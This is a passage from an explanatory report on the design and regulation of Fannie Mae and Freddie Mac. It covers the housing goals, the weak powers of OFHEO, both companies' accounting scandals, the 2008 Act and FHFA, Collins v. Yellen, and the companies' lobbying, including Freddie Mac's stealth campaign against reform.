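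There is therefore strong evidence that the housing goals did not cause the subprime boom. Other investors, who had no such goals, bought about three-quarters of the senior private securities. The evidence is weaker on whether the goals contributed to the companies' own failure. The goals probably had some effect on which loans the companies accepted, but the wish to regain market share and profit explains more of the shift.

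### Ways to write a public mission

The simplest choice is a broad mission, such as promoting stability in the mortgage market. It lets managers respond to events that no drafter foresaw, and it gives them no percentage target to manipulate. But a company can present almost any expansion as serving it, as Mudd did in his 2007 request. If Congress wants a broad mission, it can limit how the company pursues it. For instance, a charter could require the company to support the market through guarantees and allow it to buy mortgages for its own portfolio only in a declared emergency and for a fixed time.

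Numerical targets make the public duty easier to check. Cornelissen and McCann (2024), writing for a consumer group in *The Affordable Housing Goals for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, value the goals as a way for the public to hold the companies to their purpose. Congress has kept the goals, though a 2008 law replaced the old ones with separate goals for home purchases, refinancing and apartment buildings. FHFA put this change into effect with its *2010–2011 Enterprise Housing Goals* and now resets the goals every three years.

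But a company will look for the cheapest way to meet a target. Bhutta found that lending after 2005 increased most clearly in fairly stable neighborhoods, where expansion probably cost the companies least. Places in steeper decline gained less. Brevoort (2022) found a similar problem under the Community Reinvestment Act, which gives banks credit for buying loans in lower-income areas. Banks bought more of these loans, but lenders did not make more of them. The banks were mostly buying loans that would otherwise have gone to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

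Setting the level of a target is also hard. A company gets credit for business it would have done anyway if the target is too easy, and it may make bad loans to meet one that is too hard. A drafter can reduce the risk of bad loans by counting only those that meet a minimum quality standard, or by withdrawing credit for loans that default early. Strict rules of this kind would also exclude some borrowers the target was meant to help.

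Congress could instead pay for the public purpose directly. The American Interest, a policy magazine, argues that the 1992 goals in effect replaced money for federal housing programs, letting Congress pursue the same aims without spending anything. A separate subsidy would appear in the budget, and Congress could direct it to particular families through any lender. The $3.9 billion that CBO estimated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept from their subsidy in 2000 would have paid for 390,000 down-payment grants of $10,000 each. But a later Congress can cut such grants, and they can push up prices where houses are scarce.

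One draft Senate bill would have replaced the goals with an incentive system funded by fees. Pro Builder, a trade magazine, reports that supporters expected it to encourage lending to underserved borrowers, while opponents worried about confusion over how much money would be available. A panel of housing experts surveyed by the property website Zillow predicted that replacing the goals would reduce lending to these borrowers, but split over whether it would target help better. This is only a forecast, but it points to an advantage of the goals, which continue from year to year without a vote on spending.

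A funded subsidy is usually better than targets for a shareholder-owned company, because managers then don't have to decide how much profit to give up for the public. Targets make more sense when Congress is unlikely to keep funding a subsidy and the company has enough of its own capital at stake to avoid bad loans. The choice will matter again if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac return to private owners. According to the Steers Center's *The Ghost of Nightmare Past, Present, and Future*, Democratic lawmakers warned in 2025 that a rushed privatization could weaken the companies' housing mission or bring back the incentives they had before 2008.

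## Designing the regulator

OFHEO had fewer powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac than bank regulators had over banks. FHFA, a much stronger agency, replaced it in 2008, less than six weeks before the government took over both companies. FHFA's strength has since raised concern that a president can run the companies through its director.

### What OFHEO could not do

In 1991, GAO's *Improved Regulatory Structure and Minimum Capital Standards Are Needed for Government-Sponsored Enterprises* listed the powers that a regulator of such companies would need: to write rules, monitor the companies' finances, set minimum capital, punish violations and charge the companies for the cost of supervision. Bank regulators had similar powers, which Congress strengthened that year. OFHEO got weaker versions of some of these powers and lacked others.

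OFHEO's funding was one weakness. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets its own fees and collects them from the banks. According to the Richmond Fed, the House voted in 1991 to fund OFHEO from dedicated fees too. In the fall of 1992, Fannie Mae objected that OFHEO would have too much say over risk-based capital. Press reports described a compromise in which the capital provision stayed in the bill but OFHEO's funding moved into Congress's yearly appropriations.

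Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still paid OFHEO's costs, so the change saved taxpayers nothing, but OFHEO could now spend only what Congress approved each year. As the companies grew, a fee based on their assets would have paid for more examiners automatically. Instead, OFHEO had to ask Congress for them, and the companies could lobby against each request. Fannie Mae had argued in 1992 that OFHEO lacked the expertise to set capital standards and might cause a nationwide credit crunch. That was a reasonable worry about a new agency, but less secure funding made it harder for OFHEO to acquire that expertise.

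OFHEO also had little control over capital. A bank regulator could require a bank to hold more capital if it thought the bank was taking unusual risks, but OFHEO could not raise the statutory minimums. If guaranteed loans became riskier, its main way to demand more capital was the risk-based test, which took ten years to develop.

Under the 1991 banking law, a bank whose capital fell below a set level had to restrict its growth. GAO reported in 2008 that OFHEO still had no comparable authority. After the accounting scandals, OFHEO obtained limits on Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's portfolios through agreements with the companies, which would have had less reason to agree had they been in better standing.

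OFHEO could not bring lawsuits on its own or replace a company's executives, and a 1992 revision of the bill had made it harder for OFHEO to impose fines. It could put an insolvent company into conservatorship but not into receivership, the process for winding up or replacing a failed company. If a company owes $110 billion and has assets worth $100 billion, a receiver can sell the assets and pay creditors about 91 cents on the dollar. A conservator who keeps the company running has to keep paying its debts, and needs another $10 billion to cover them. Creditors could see that the law had no orderly way to impose losses on them, which made official denials of a guarantee even less believable.

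OFHEO, an independent office within HUD, oversaw the companies' safety and soundness, while the housing secretary set their housing goals and, as GAO described in 1997, kept general regulatory power over both. There was a case for this division, since a regulator responsible only for safety has no reason to excuse bad loans because they serve a good cause. But HUD could raise a housing goal without being responsible for the capital behind the extra loans, and OFHEO could not change the goal even if it was concerned about that capital. A third regulator supervised the Federal Home Loan Banks, although GAO noted in 2005 that their risks were increasingly similar to those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

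### Why the capital test took ten years

The 1992 Act required OFHEO to publish every detail of its risk-based capital test through the federal rule-making process. That process requires an agency to propose a rule, invite comments, answer them and clear the result with other agencies, which can take years even for a simple rule. This rule contained a complete statistical model of mortgage defaults, interest rates and house prices. The test was not in force until 2002.

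By then the model was already out of date. OFHEO had built it on mortgage data from 1979 to 1997, before many of the changes in lending standards that preceded the crisis. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that OFHEO never changed the model or its settings while the rule was in force. In the housing bust, defaults were four to five times as high as the model predicted. The economists blame the 1992 Act for much of this, because any update meant another round of rule-making, and OFHEO lacked the time, money and political support for one.

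The test also assumed too mild a path for house prices, which rose for the first ten quarters of its adverse scenario. Suppose a family owes $300,000 on a house worth $330,000. If prices fall 15 percent at once, the house is worth $280,500, and the company loses money on a default because a sale doesn't cover the loan. If prices first rise 8 percent and then fall 15 percent, the house is worth about $303,000, and a sale still covers the loan, so the company loses nothing.

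According to the same research, a model with current loan data would have forecast defaults much better from 2005. With current house prices, OFHEO's own model would have shown by late 2006 that the companies lacked the capital for a national slump, giving nearly two years' warning. Choosing a good model is easier after a crisis than before one, and many banks and regulators made the same mistake about house prices, but OFHEO could have noticed that its data ended in 1997 even if its forecasts were no better than theirs.

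Congress had a defensible reason to require publication, which let the companies check the calculations and protected them from a regulator that might invent requirements. But it also made each correction take too long to be useful. A better statute would set the standard, such as surviving a severe national fall in house prices, and let the regulator update the data and scenario every year after a short comment period.

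### Freddie Mac's hidden profits

In January 2003 Freddie Mac said that it would have to revise its past accounts. On 4 June OFHEO reported to Congress that its examinations had found both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac "financially sound and well-managed", according to the record of a later Senate Banking Committee hearing. According to OFHEO testimony, its director ordered a special examination of Freddie Mac three days later because the company was about to announce the abrupt departure of three of its principal officers.

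OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Freddie Mac* (2003) traces the discovery of the problem to the company's change of auditors in 2002. OFHEO's own examiners had not found it. Freddie Mac had been hiding profits, not losses. According to Jickling's *Accounting and Management Problems at Freddie Mac* (2007), the corrected accounts raised net income for 2002 and earlier years by $5.0 billion. A company that hides profit in a good year can report it in a bad one, and Freddie Mac wanted investors to think of it as "Steady Freddie".

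Freddie Mac used interest-rate swaps to move $400 million of operating earnings from 2001 into later years. A company can do this by entering swaps that, for example, cost it $100 million this year and return about the same amount over the next several years, which lowers this year's profit and raises later profits. Freddie Mac also kept its loan-loss reserves unusually high from 1998 to 2002, while actual losses were falling, although its managers and directors knew that the SEC had criticized the practice. The executives' bonus pool depended partly on earnings per share, so moving profit into later years also helped secure later bonuses.

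The company's board did not follow up on the warnings it received. The president's appointees to the board were no help because they served an average of just over 14 months, and OFHEO recommended abolishing their seats. A charter that relies on public directors to oversee a hybrid company needs to give them longer terms and someone to report to.

Freddie Mac paid a $125 million penalty, which OFHEO called the largest imposed by a safety and soundness regulator. OFHEO also froze executives' compensation, and it lists the removal of the chief executive and general counsel among its actions. It had no power to replace executives itself, so it had to work through the company's board.

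### Fannie Mae's bonus targets

OFHEO turned next to Fannie Mae and published its main criticisms in September 2004. The SEC then directed the company to correct its accounts from 2002 to mid-2004. OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (May 2006) followed a review of nearly 8 million pages of documents. It compares the company's reported profit per share with the figure at which executives would receive their maximum annual bonus.

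| Year | Target for the maximum bonus | Reported earnings per share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $2.480 | $2.4764 | 0.36 cents below |
| 1997 | $2.840 | $2.8325 | 0.75 cents below |
| 1998 | $3.230 | $3.2309 | 0.09 cents above |
| 1999 | $3.690 | $3.7199 | 2.99 cents above |
| 2000 | $4.274 | $4.2874 | 1.34 cents above |

The most senior executives' whole annual bonus depended on this number. Beating the maximum target earned them nothing extra that year, so once they expected to reach it, they had a reason to push any further income into the next year. In 2001 profits rose too fast for them to do this, and earnings went well past the target.

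The clearest case, from 1998, involves mortgages that Fannie Mae bought for more than face value. It spread the extra cost over the expected life of each loan. Suppose it pays $306,000 for a $300,000 mortgage that it expects to last ten years. In simplified form, it records an expense of $600 a year. Two years later, interest rates fall, and it now expects the borrower to refinance five years after the purchase. The expense should have been $1,200 a year, or $2,400 so far, but Fannie Mae has recorded only $1,200. It has to record the missing $1,200 at once.

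Rates fell in 1998, and Fannie Mae estimated the catch-up expense at about $440 million. The company put off about $200 million of it. Recording that amount would have cut earnings by roughly 19 cents a share before tax, leaving them far short of the target for the maximum bonus. In a memo that August, a senior executive had expressed confidence that a "non-recurring earnings piggy bank" held enough to reach $3.21 a share, but warned that the maximum bonus required $3.23.

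A much smaller entry supplied the last fraction of a cent per share that Fannie Mae needed to reach the target. OFHEO's *Notice of Charges* (2006) against three former executives alleges that the company had $22.5 million in a holding account and moved only $3.9 million of it into income. Fannie Mae made the entry on 9 January 1999 and dated it to the end of 1998. The company had a little over a billion shares, so the entry added more than 0.2 cents a share after tax, and earnings cleared the target by 0.09 cents.

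In 1999 Fannie Mae's new chief executive, Franklin Raines, set a goal of doubling earnings per share to $6.46 by 2003, and all employees received stock options that depended on it. The head of internal audit told the internal auditors, who should have been checking the figures, that "every one of you must have 6.46 branded in your brains". The corrected accounts show that Fannie Mae did pass $6.46 in 2003, so the growth was not simply invented, but also that it was breaking the minimum capital rule throughout 2002 and 2003.

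In May 2006 OFHEO estimated that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion. The final correction, announced that December, was $6.3 billion through June 2004. According to OFHEO's *Fannie Mae Façade* (2006), Raines received over $90 million from 1998 through 2003, of which over $52 million depended directly on earnings-per-share targets. The company agreed to pay $400 million to settle with OFHEO and the SEC (OFHEO 2006) and spent more than $1 billion reconstructing its accounts. Shareholders bore both costs, even though OFHEO had concluded that the bonuses came at their expense.

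In December 2006, OFHEO charged Raines and two other former executives, the chief financial officer and the controller. They settled in 2008 without admitting wrongdoing. In 2012 a federal judge ruled for all three in a shareholders' lawsuit, finding too little evidence that they had intended to deceive investors. The accounting errors are well established, but OFHEO's account of the executives' motives is more open to dispute.

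The Congressional Research Service's *Accounting Problems at Fannie Mae* found no indication that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had concealed fundamental financial problems, as the energy trader Enron had. The accounting manipulation still mattered for supervision, because OFHEO measured capital from each company's own books. For example, OFHEO's first risk-based test found a capital surplus at Fannie Mae using accounts that the company later had to correct. The companies' exemption from SEC registration had removed another check on their figures. In 2003, OFHEO proposed that Congress repeal the exemption unless OFHEO itself imposed mandatory disclosures.

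The scandals showed that OFHEO could investigate misconduct thoroughly once someone else had exposed it, but preventing the next problem was harder. While OFHEO was examining past accounts, the companies were moving into riskier loans. In its own account of 2006, OFHEO described its regulatory framework as "relatively weak".

### What the 2008 Act changed

The Housing and Economic Recovery Act closed most of the gaps.

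| | OFHEO, under the 1992 Act | FHFA, under the 2008 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees from the companies, within limits that Congress approved each year | Fees that FHFA sets, outside yearly appropriations |
| Minimum capital | Fixed in the statute | FHFA can set higher levels |
| Risk-based capital | A test that Congress largely prescribed | FHFA designs the requirement |
| Portfolio | No automatic limits when capital fell | FHFA sets standards and can order sales |
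| Insolvent company | Conservatorship | Conservatorship or receivership |
| Housing goals and new products | HUD | FHFA |
| Companies supervised | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Those two and the Federal Home Loan Banks |

The Act also gave FHFA stronger powers to remove executives and limit their severance pay, and created an inspector general to audit the agency. A single director would run FHFA for a five-year term. The president could dismiss the director only "for cause", which normally means misconduct or neglect of duty, not a disagreement about policy.

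These powers came too late to show whether they could have prevented the failure. Bank regulators already had similar powers, yet IndyMac and Washington Mutual, two large thrifts under federal supervision, also failed in 2008. A stronger OFHEO would still have had to be willing to demand billions of dollars of new capital during a housing boom, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac looked profitable and few people in Congress wanted less mortgage lending. The 1992 Act made such a demand slow and easy to resist, even if OFHEO had seen the danger.

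Receivership also proved a weaker threat in practice than in law. The power to impose losses on creditors makes investors more careful only if they expect the regulator to use it. FHFA had that power by September 2008 but chose conservatorship for both companies.

### *Collins v. Yellen*

Some shareholders sued over the net worth sweep, the 2012 change that sent nearly all of the companies' profits to the Treasury. They argued that FHFA had broken the 2008 Act, and that the limit on the president's power to dismiss its director was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court ruled on both claims in *Collins v. Yellen* in June 2021.

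All nine justices rejected the shareholders' statutory claim. The shareholders argued that a conservator's job is to preserve a company's assets, and that FHFA had given the profits away. But the 2008 Act forbids courts to "restrain or affect" FHFA's use of its powers as conservator, so the claim could succeed only if FHFA had exceeded those powers. The Act lets the conservator act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency", and the Court read this to include the interests of the public that the agency serves. FHFA could reasonably have concluded that the sweep protected the companies' access to Treasury money, even if a different plan would have been better for shareholders.

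This result involves a trade-off. If investors could ask a court to halt each decision, a conservator might be unable to act in a crisis. But the wording that prevents this also leaves shareholders with little protection once FHFA takes control, and potential investors in a future hybrid company will know about the case.

The shareholders won the argument about the president's power by seven votes to two. A year earlier, in a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Court had ruled that Congress could not give an agency's sole director this kind of protection from dismissal. FHFA's defenders replied that FHFA was smaller, mostly regulated a few companies with federal charters, and was managing private businesses as conservator. The majority held that these differences did not matter. In the Court's view, the president must be able to control FHFA's director because the director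 carries out federal law.

The ruling did not give the shareholders their money back. The Court had faulted the rule on dismissing directors, not their appointment, so their decisions remained valid. Shareholders would have to show that the rule had harmed them, for instance by stopping a president who wanted to dismiss a director and change the sweep. The Court left that question to the lower courts.

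The ruling led President Biden to dismiss FHFA's director, Mark Calabria, the same day. Calabria, a Trump appointee, had wanted to build up the companies' capital and release them from government control.

A good argument for making the director answer to the president is that FHFA controls two companies that back almost half of the country's mortgage debt, and voters have no other direct way to change how it runs them. Congress had limited the president's power to remove the director because easy mortgage credit is popular right away, while its costs come later, often under a different president. After *Collins*, the president can immediately fire a director who refuses to loosen credit before an election.

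### A regulator close to the president

Bill Pulte, whose grandfather founded the homebuilder PulteGroup, became FHFA's director in March 2025 as President Trump's appointee. Within days he made himself chair of both companies' boards, a role earlier FHFA directors had left to others, and replaced many of the boards' members. Freddie Mac's chief executive lost her job the same month, and Fannie Mae's left in October.

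This changed less in law than it seems to. As conservator, FHFA already holds the powers of the companies' shareholders, directors and officers, so Pulte could have overruled any chair. A supporter could add that one person is now plainly responsible for companies that depend on public money. Fannie Mae dismissed more than a hundred employees in April 2025, accusing them of unethical conduct, including helping to commit fraud. Pulte defended the dismissals as necessary for the safety of the housing system.

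Supervision depends on someone being willing to tell a company's leaders that they are wrong. FHFA's director now chairs both companies' boards, so examiners who criticize a decision by either board are criticizing their own boss. The conflict began in 2008, when FHFA became both regulator and conservator, and the chairmanships made it more direct. Replacing directors and executives also gives their successors reason to fear losing their jobs if they disagree.

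Pulte has also used the office for purposes beyond housing finance. In 2025 he referred several of Trump's political opponents to the Justice Department for alleged mortgage fraud, which they denied. He has responded that mortgage fraud deserves prosecution whoever commits it. He is right in principle, but a regulator with access to mortgage records needs to show that it chooses cases without regard to politics, and a director whom the president can dismiss at any time will find that hard to prove.

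In June 2026 Trump chose Pulte to serve as acting director of national intelligence from the end of the month, while remaining at FHFA. The choice stunned Washington because Pulte had no background in intelligence, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump taps Wall Street top cop Jay Clayton as spy chief* (2026). Trump defended it by saying that Pulte would serve only temporarily and that interviews for a permanent director were under way, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump says Pulte will only be temporary intelligence director* (2026).

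National Mortgage News' *Warren and Schumer warn spy chief Pulte on housing regulator role* (2026) reported on 27 July that two leading Senate Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, wanted Pulte to prove he was still doing the housing job or resign. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as the permanent intelligence director the next day, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as Trump's next intelligence chief* (2026). Pulte's intelligence appointment was temporary, as Trump had promised, but for about four weeks he had led the country's intelligence agencies while also regulating two companies with trillions of dollars of obligations.

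Pulte was still FHFA's director in October 2026. Williams (2026, *In oversight preview, Dems demand FHFA's Pulte testify*) reported that he planned to slash the budget of the agency's inspector general, and that Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee wanted him to testify about it. The inspector general's money comes from the fees FHFA collects. Congress took FHFA out of the yearly appropriations process so that the companies could no longer use the process against their regulator, but it also lost a regular occasion to question the director's spending.

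A new charter could limit this danger without protecting the director from dismissal. Congress could bar the regulator from chairing or managing a company it supervises, or from holding a second senior government post. It could set the inspector general's budget as a fixed share of the agency's fees, and require the director to publish any White House instruction about a particular company. It could also give the conservator's job to a separate official, so that the regulator would again judge someone else's decisions, but in a crisis the two might disagree about a company days from failure.

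A commission whose members serve staggered terms would slow a president's efforts to replace the agency's leadership. But the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect even commissioners from dismissal, so a drafter should not rely on staggered terms alone. Commissioners would still have to vote and could publish dissents, which would make it harder for a president to change the companies' course with a single phone call.

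## Limiting the enterprise's political influence

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owed much of their profit to privileges that Congress could take away, and they spent heavily to keep them. From 1999 to 2008 they reported spending more than $164 million on lobbying, according to *Securitization and Derivatives*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. That spending helps explain why their regulator stayed weak for so long, although the companies also had sincere supporters in both parties.

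### Why a hybrid charter attracts lobbying

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could lose much of their profit to a single law that raised their capital requirements, capped their portfolios or charged them for the implied guarantee, whereas an ordinary mortgage company loses its profit to competitors that offer something better. The Furman Center article estimates that cheap debt and low capital requirements were worth roughly $10 billion to the two companies' shareholders and managers in 2005. The companies spent $22.7 million on lobbying that year, which paid for itself if it cut the chance of losing one year's benefit by about a quarter of a percentage point.

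Taxpayers had little reason to fight back. $10 billion divided among about 110 million American households is around $90 each, and it appeared on no tax bill. Learning about mortgage guarantees and writing to a senator would have taken a household more than $90 worth of time.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had more reason to lobby because only the two of them shared the benefit. Suppose a favorable rule is worth $100 million to an industry, and winning it takes a $10 million campaign. In an industry of 100 equal firms, each would gain $1 million, so each would rather let the others pay. With only two firms, each would gain $50 million, so either would be willing to pay for the whole campaign.

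Scholars studied the problem well before 2008. In *Government-Sponsored Enterprises as Federal Instrumentalities* (1989), Ronald Moe and Thomas Stanton asked how to reconcile private management with public accountability. Jonathan Koppell argued in *The Politics of Quasi-Government* (2003) that the government finds hybrid organizations harder to control than its own agencies. One reason is that a hybrid has more ways to influence Congress. Unlike an agency, Fannie Mae could hire lobbyists and raise money for candidates. It could also tell Congress, as an ordinary company could not, that it was carrying out a duty Congress had given it. OFHEO found in 2006 that Fannie Mae's executives had presented the company's goals as essentially the same as the government's.

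### How the companies built support

The companies' reported lobbying spending rose from $12.1 million in 2000 to a record $13.3 million in 2001, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSE Lobbying Climbs to $13 Million Plus*. In 2005, while Congress was considering tighter oversight, Fannie Mae spent $10.1 million and Freddie Mac $12.6 million, according to Inman's *Fannie Mae lobbying spend grows* (2006). Only the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Medical Association spent more on lobbying between 1998 and 2008, according to ProPublica's *Freddie Spent Millions to Make Republican Friends*.

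Much of the money went to outside lobbying firms. The two companies employed 42 of them in the first three months of 2008, according to KALW's *How Fannie, Freddie Became Kings Of The Hill* (2008). Joshua Rosner, a financial analyst and critic of the companies, told CNN (2008) that they had tied up almost every lobbying firm in Washington, "whether they used them or not". A firm that takes a company's money is unlikely to work for its opponents, so the companies could benefit from hiring lobbyists they did not use.

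The companies' employees and political action committees, which collect employees' donations for candidates, gave money to lawmakers of both parties. *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Invest in Lawmakers* (2008) listed 354 members of Congress who had received a total of $4.8 million since 1989, 57 percent of it for Democrats. The average was about $13,600 each over as much as two decades, which looks more like an effort to stay on good terms with everyone than an attempt to buy particular votes.

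Freddie Mac also held fundraisers for federal candidates. In April 2006 it agreed to pay $3.8 million over them, the largest civil penalty that the Federal Election Commission (2006), which enforces campaign finance law, had ever obtained. The commission alleged that Freddie Mac had used company resources to put on 85 of these events between 2000 and 2003, many of them dinners at a Washington restaurant. The events raised about $1.7 million for candidates, including members of the House committee that oversaw the company. In internal documents, Freddie Mac called the events "Political Risk Management" and explained that it lacked the well-funded PAC that most large corporations had.

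Freddie Mac neither contested nor conceded the allegations about the fundraisers. But it admitted giving $150,000 to the Republican Governors Association in 2002, which was illegal because a federally chartered corporation may not contribute to any election campaign. The case began with a complaint from Public Citizen, a watchdog group, which notes that public records at the time did not prove that Freddie Mac was paying for the events.

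Both companies hired people with political experience. James Johnson, who ran Fannie Mae for most of the 1990s, had managed Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. His successor, Franklin Raines, came from the White House, where he had been budget director. After Johnson left, Fannie Mae paid him at least $300,000 a year for consulting and a pension of $71,000 a month, according to CBS News. The company also hired Kenneth Starr, the prosecutor who had investigated President Clinton, to lobby against the release of its executives' pay. Freddie Mac's consultants in 2006 included Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House, according to PR Watch's *Freddie Mac Interrogates Itself*. Armando Falcon, OFHEO's director from 1999 to 2005, told Institutional Investor that so many people were on the payroll that nobody could criticize the companies.

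Fannie Mae also built support outside Washington. Starting in the 1990s, it opened "partnership offices" around the country, which worked with local governments and housing groups and gave members of Congress projects to announce at home. Its charitable foundation made grants to community organizations. Many of these projects did good, which is partly why they were politically useful. A housing group that depended on a Fannie Mae grant had reason to defend the company, or at least not criticize it, even if no one asked it to.

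The companies also joined builders, real estate agents, nonprofit groups and consumer advocates in a lobbying association called the Homeownership Alliance. These allies had their own reasons to want plentiful mortgages, and a senator might be more willing to listen to a builder from their own state than to a mortgage company's lobbyist.

Fannie Mae also sought influence through research. It commissioned the reassuring 2002 paper by Stiglitz and colleagues. Earlier, in 1997, Johnson complained to OFHEO's director that the agency had let its staff present papers without first discussing them with Fannie Mae.

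### The fight over OFHEO's budget

Fannie Mae wanted OFHEO to keep depending on Congress for its annual budget. In January 2000 William Maloni, a senior Fannie Mae lobbyist, sent Raines a list of requests that included "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process". OFHEO concluded that the company wanted a regulator so short of money and expertise that Fannie Mae would in effect regulate itself.

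Fannie Mae also tried to set other agencies against OFHEO. In 2001 one of its outside lawyers asked whether HUD might help the company block the new capital test. In 2004, while OFHEO was examining its accounts, Fannie Mae prepared to tell the SEC that OFHEO had no authority to require corrections.

OFHEO was part of HUD, so HUD's inspector general could investigate it. Members of Congress requested four such investigations between late 2002 and mid-2004:

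- One examined the pay of OFHEO's public and congressional relations staff and found it comparable to pay at other regulators.
- Another examined the basis for OFHEO's conclusions about the two companies. The inspector general ended it without a finding.
- An investigation of OFHEO's spending checked whether at least 60 percent of its budget went to supervision, as its 2004 funding law required.
- The last looked into whether OFHEO had leaked confidential information about Fannie Mae.

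Fannie Mae's lobbyists had helped write the rule requiring OFHEO, the company's safety regulator, to spend at least 60 percent of its budget on supervision. Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge of HUD's budget, put it into the law. An audit found that OFHEO had complied, but the Senate's next funding bill raised the requirement to 80 percent, according to National Mortgage News' *OFHEO Met 60% GSE Oversight Mandate*. The higher figure would have left only a fifth of the budget for everything else, though it sounds reasonable to make a safety regulator spend its money on supervision.

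Bond requested the leak investigation in April 2004. On 31 March, a day before the Senate Banking Committee was due to take up a reform bill, OFHEO had announced that Fannie Mae might have to correct its accounts. National Mortgage News' *Senator Seeks Probe of OFHEO* reports that Bond suspected an attempt to influence the committee. OFHEO later found a nearly identical draft of Bond's letter on Fannie Mae's computers, dated almost two weeks before Bond sent it. CFO's *Fannie Bond Lobbied on Investigation* (2006) reports that Duane Duncan, the company's head lobbyist, confirmed under oath that Bond had sent the letter at Fannie Mae's request. Bond's spokesman told St. Louis Public Radio (2006) that the senator only wanted to make sure the regulators were doing their job.

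A complaint drafted by a company can still be fair, and a regulator that releases damaging information the day before a vote should expect questions. The two sides drew different conclusions from the inspector general's report. Senator Kit Bond's office said in *HUD IG Report Exposes OFHEO Attempt to Overstate Fannie Mae Problems* (2004) that OFHEO's leaders had ignored their staff's recommendations in order to embarrass Fannie Mae. OFHEO cited the inspector general's statement that its director appeared to have broad authority to release information.

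Duncan testified that Fannie Mae's top executives expected the report to discredit OFHEO's findings on their accounts. The report was not supposed to be public, but after a campaign by Fannie Mae it appeared on a congressional website for an hour in November 2004. The company copied it and sent it to stock analysts and congressional staff. Some analysts thought it might strengthen the company's defense of its accounting, according to Asset Securitization Report's *OFHEO in the Hot Seat* (2004). A month later the SEC sided with OFHEO on the accounting.

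Fannie Mae's lobbyists also targeted Falcon, who had started the examination. In September 2004 they lobbied for the Senate's funding bill to withhold $10 million from OFHEO until it had a new director. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Senate Bill Could Force Administration's Hand on Nomination of OFHEO Director* (2004) reported that the bill gave the agency $51.21 million, so the condition applied to about a fifth of its budget. House and Senate negotiators replaced the condition with a nonbinding call for the dismissal of Falcon and the deputy director.

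OFHEO wrote the fullest account of these events and had a reason to present itself as the victim, but the draft letter and Duncan's testimony are strong evidence regardless of who collected them. The attacks did not stop the examination, and Raines lost his job that December. Congress had recently given OFHEO an extra $4.5 million for its investigations of the two companies, according to National Mortgage News' *OFHEO May Get More for GSE Probes*. Yearly budgets could therefore help OFHEO when the companies were in disgrace, but a regulator needs the money most before a scandal, when the company is popular and its lobbyists are hardest to resist.

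### The 2005 reform bills

The accounting scandals gave reformers their best chance in years. Richard Baker, a Louisiana Republican who had long criticized the companies, told Texas Public Radio (2008) that their allies had always been able to "squash any reform effort". But in October 2005, the House passed Baker's bill to replace OFHEO with a stronger regulator by 331 votes to 90. The White House opposed it as too weak, largely because it would not have shrunk the companies' portfolios enough.

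Senator Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a Senate bill in January 2005, according to PolitiFact's *Fannie, Freddie and John at odds in 2006*. The version the Senate Banking Committee approved on 28 July would have forced Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to cut their portfolios. Every Republican on the committee supported it and every Democrat opposed it.

Freddie Mac then paid DCI, a Republican consulting firm, $2 million to build opposition to Hagel's bill. *Mortgage firm arranged for stealth campaign*, an Associated Press investigation published in the Lawrence Journal-World, found that DCI had targeted 17 Republican senators in 13 states without their knowledge. The few dozen people at Freddie Mac who knew about the work called it "the stealth lobbying campaign".

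DCI looked for people in each state whom the senator would want to hear from. CBS News' *Excerpts From Freddie Mac Strategy* reproduces parts of a December 2005 progress report. In Missouri, bankers' and mortgage brokers' associations alerted their members, a credit union president met Senator Bond, and major donors phoned or wrote. In Rhode Island, Senator Lincoln Chafee heard from a close friend and from a former lieutenant governor whose children had babysat for the Chafees. The report describes several senators who had barely heard of the bill before the calls and letters began.

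Many of the callers probably meant what they said, since builders and estate agents sell more houses when mortgages are plentiful. But the senators could not tell that one of the companies the bill would regulate had organized the calls. DCI filed no lobbying reports on the work. It said it had complied with the law, and Freddie Mac described the contract as "public affairs support at the state and local level".

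In the spring of 2006, Hagel and 25 other Republican senators wrote to the majority leader, Bill Frist, asking for a vote on the bill. The Associated Press reported which of the senators targeted by the campaign had signed the letter, which allows a rough test of whether the campaign worked.

| Republican senators | Signed the letter | Did not sign | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted by DCI | 8 | 9 | 47% |
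| All others | 18 | 20 | 47% |

DCI's targets were exactly as likely to sign the letter as other Republicans. The campaign may still have had an effect, because DCI could have chosen senators who were already especially likely to support the bill. Signing a letter is also different from voting, and one of the targets, Mitch McConnell, did not sign letters to the leader because he was part of the leadership. But these numbers are not evidence that Freddie Mac's $2 million stopped the bill.

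The filibuster was a bigger obstacle. Republicans held 55 seats and needed 60 votes to overcome one, so even a united party would have needed five Democrats. Frist never brought the bill to a vote, and it died when that Congress ended.

A compromise closer to Baker's bill might have won over enough Democrats. According to DCI's progress report, Senator Jim Bunning saw the portfolio limits as the only thing holding up a final bill. Mike Oxley, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for Baker's bill, later blamed the White House for rejecting it. The administration had a sound reason to insist on limits, because the portfolios gained so much from cheap debt. In hindsight, though, the limits were the less useful half of the reform, because the guarantees caused most of the later damage. A stronger regulator could have required more capital to back the guarantees from 2006,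 but it would have had only about two years to act.

### Whether lobbying caused the weak oversight

The 1992 Act is the best evidence that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's political influence weakened their regulation. Congress had toughened its rules for thrifts only three years before it gave the two companies a weaker regulator, and the Commission attributes the difference to their political power. Falcon told the Commission that OFHEO was "almost designed to fail". James Lockhart, who later ran the agency, testified that the companies had resisted legislation that might have saved them.

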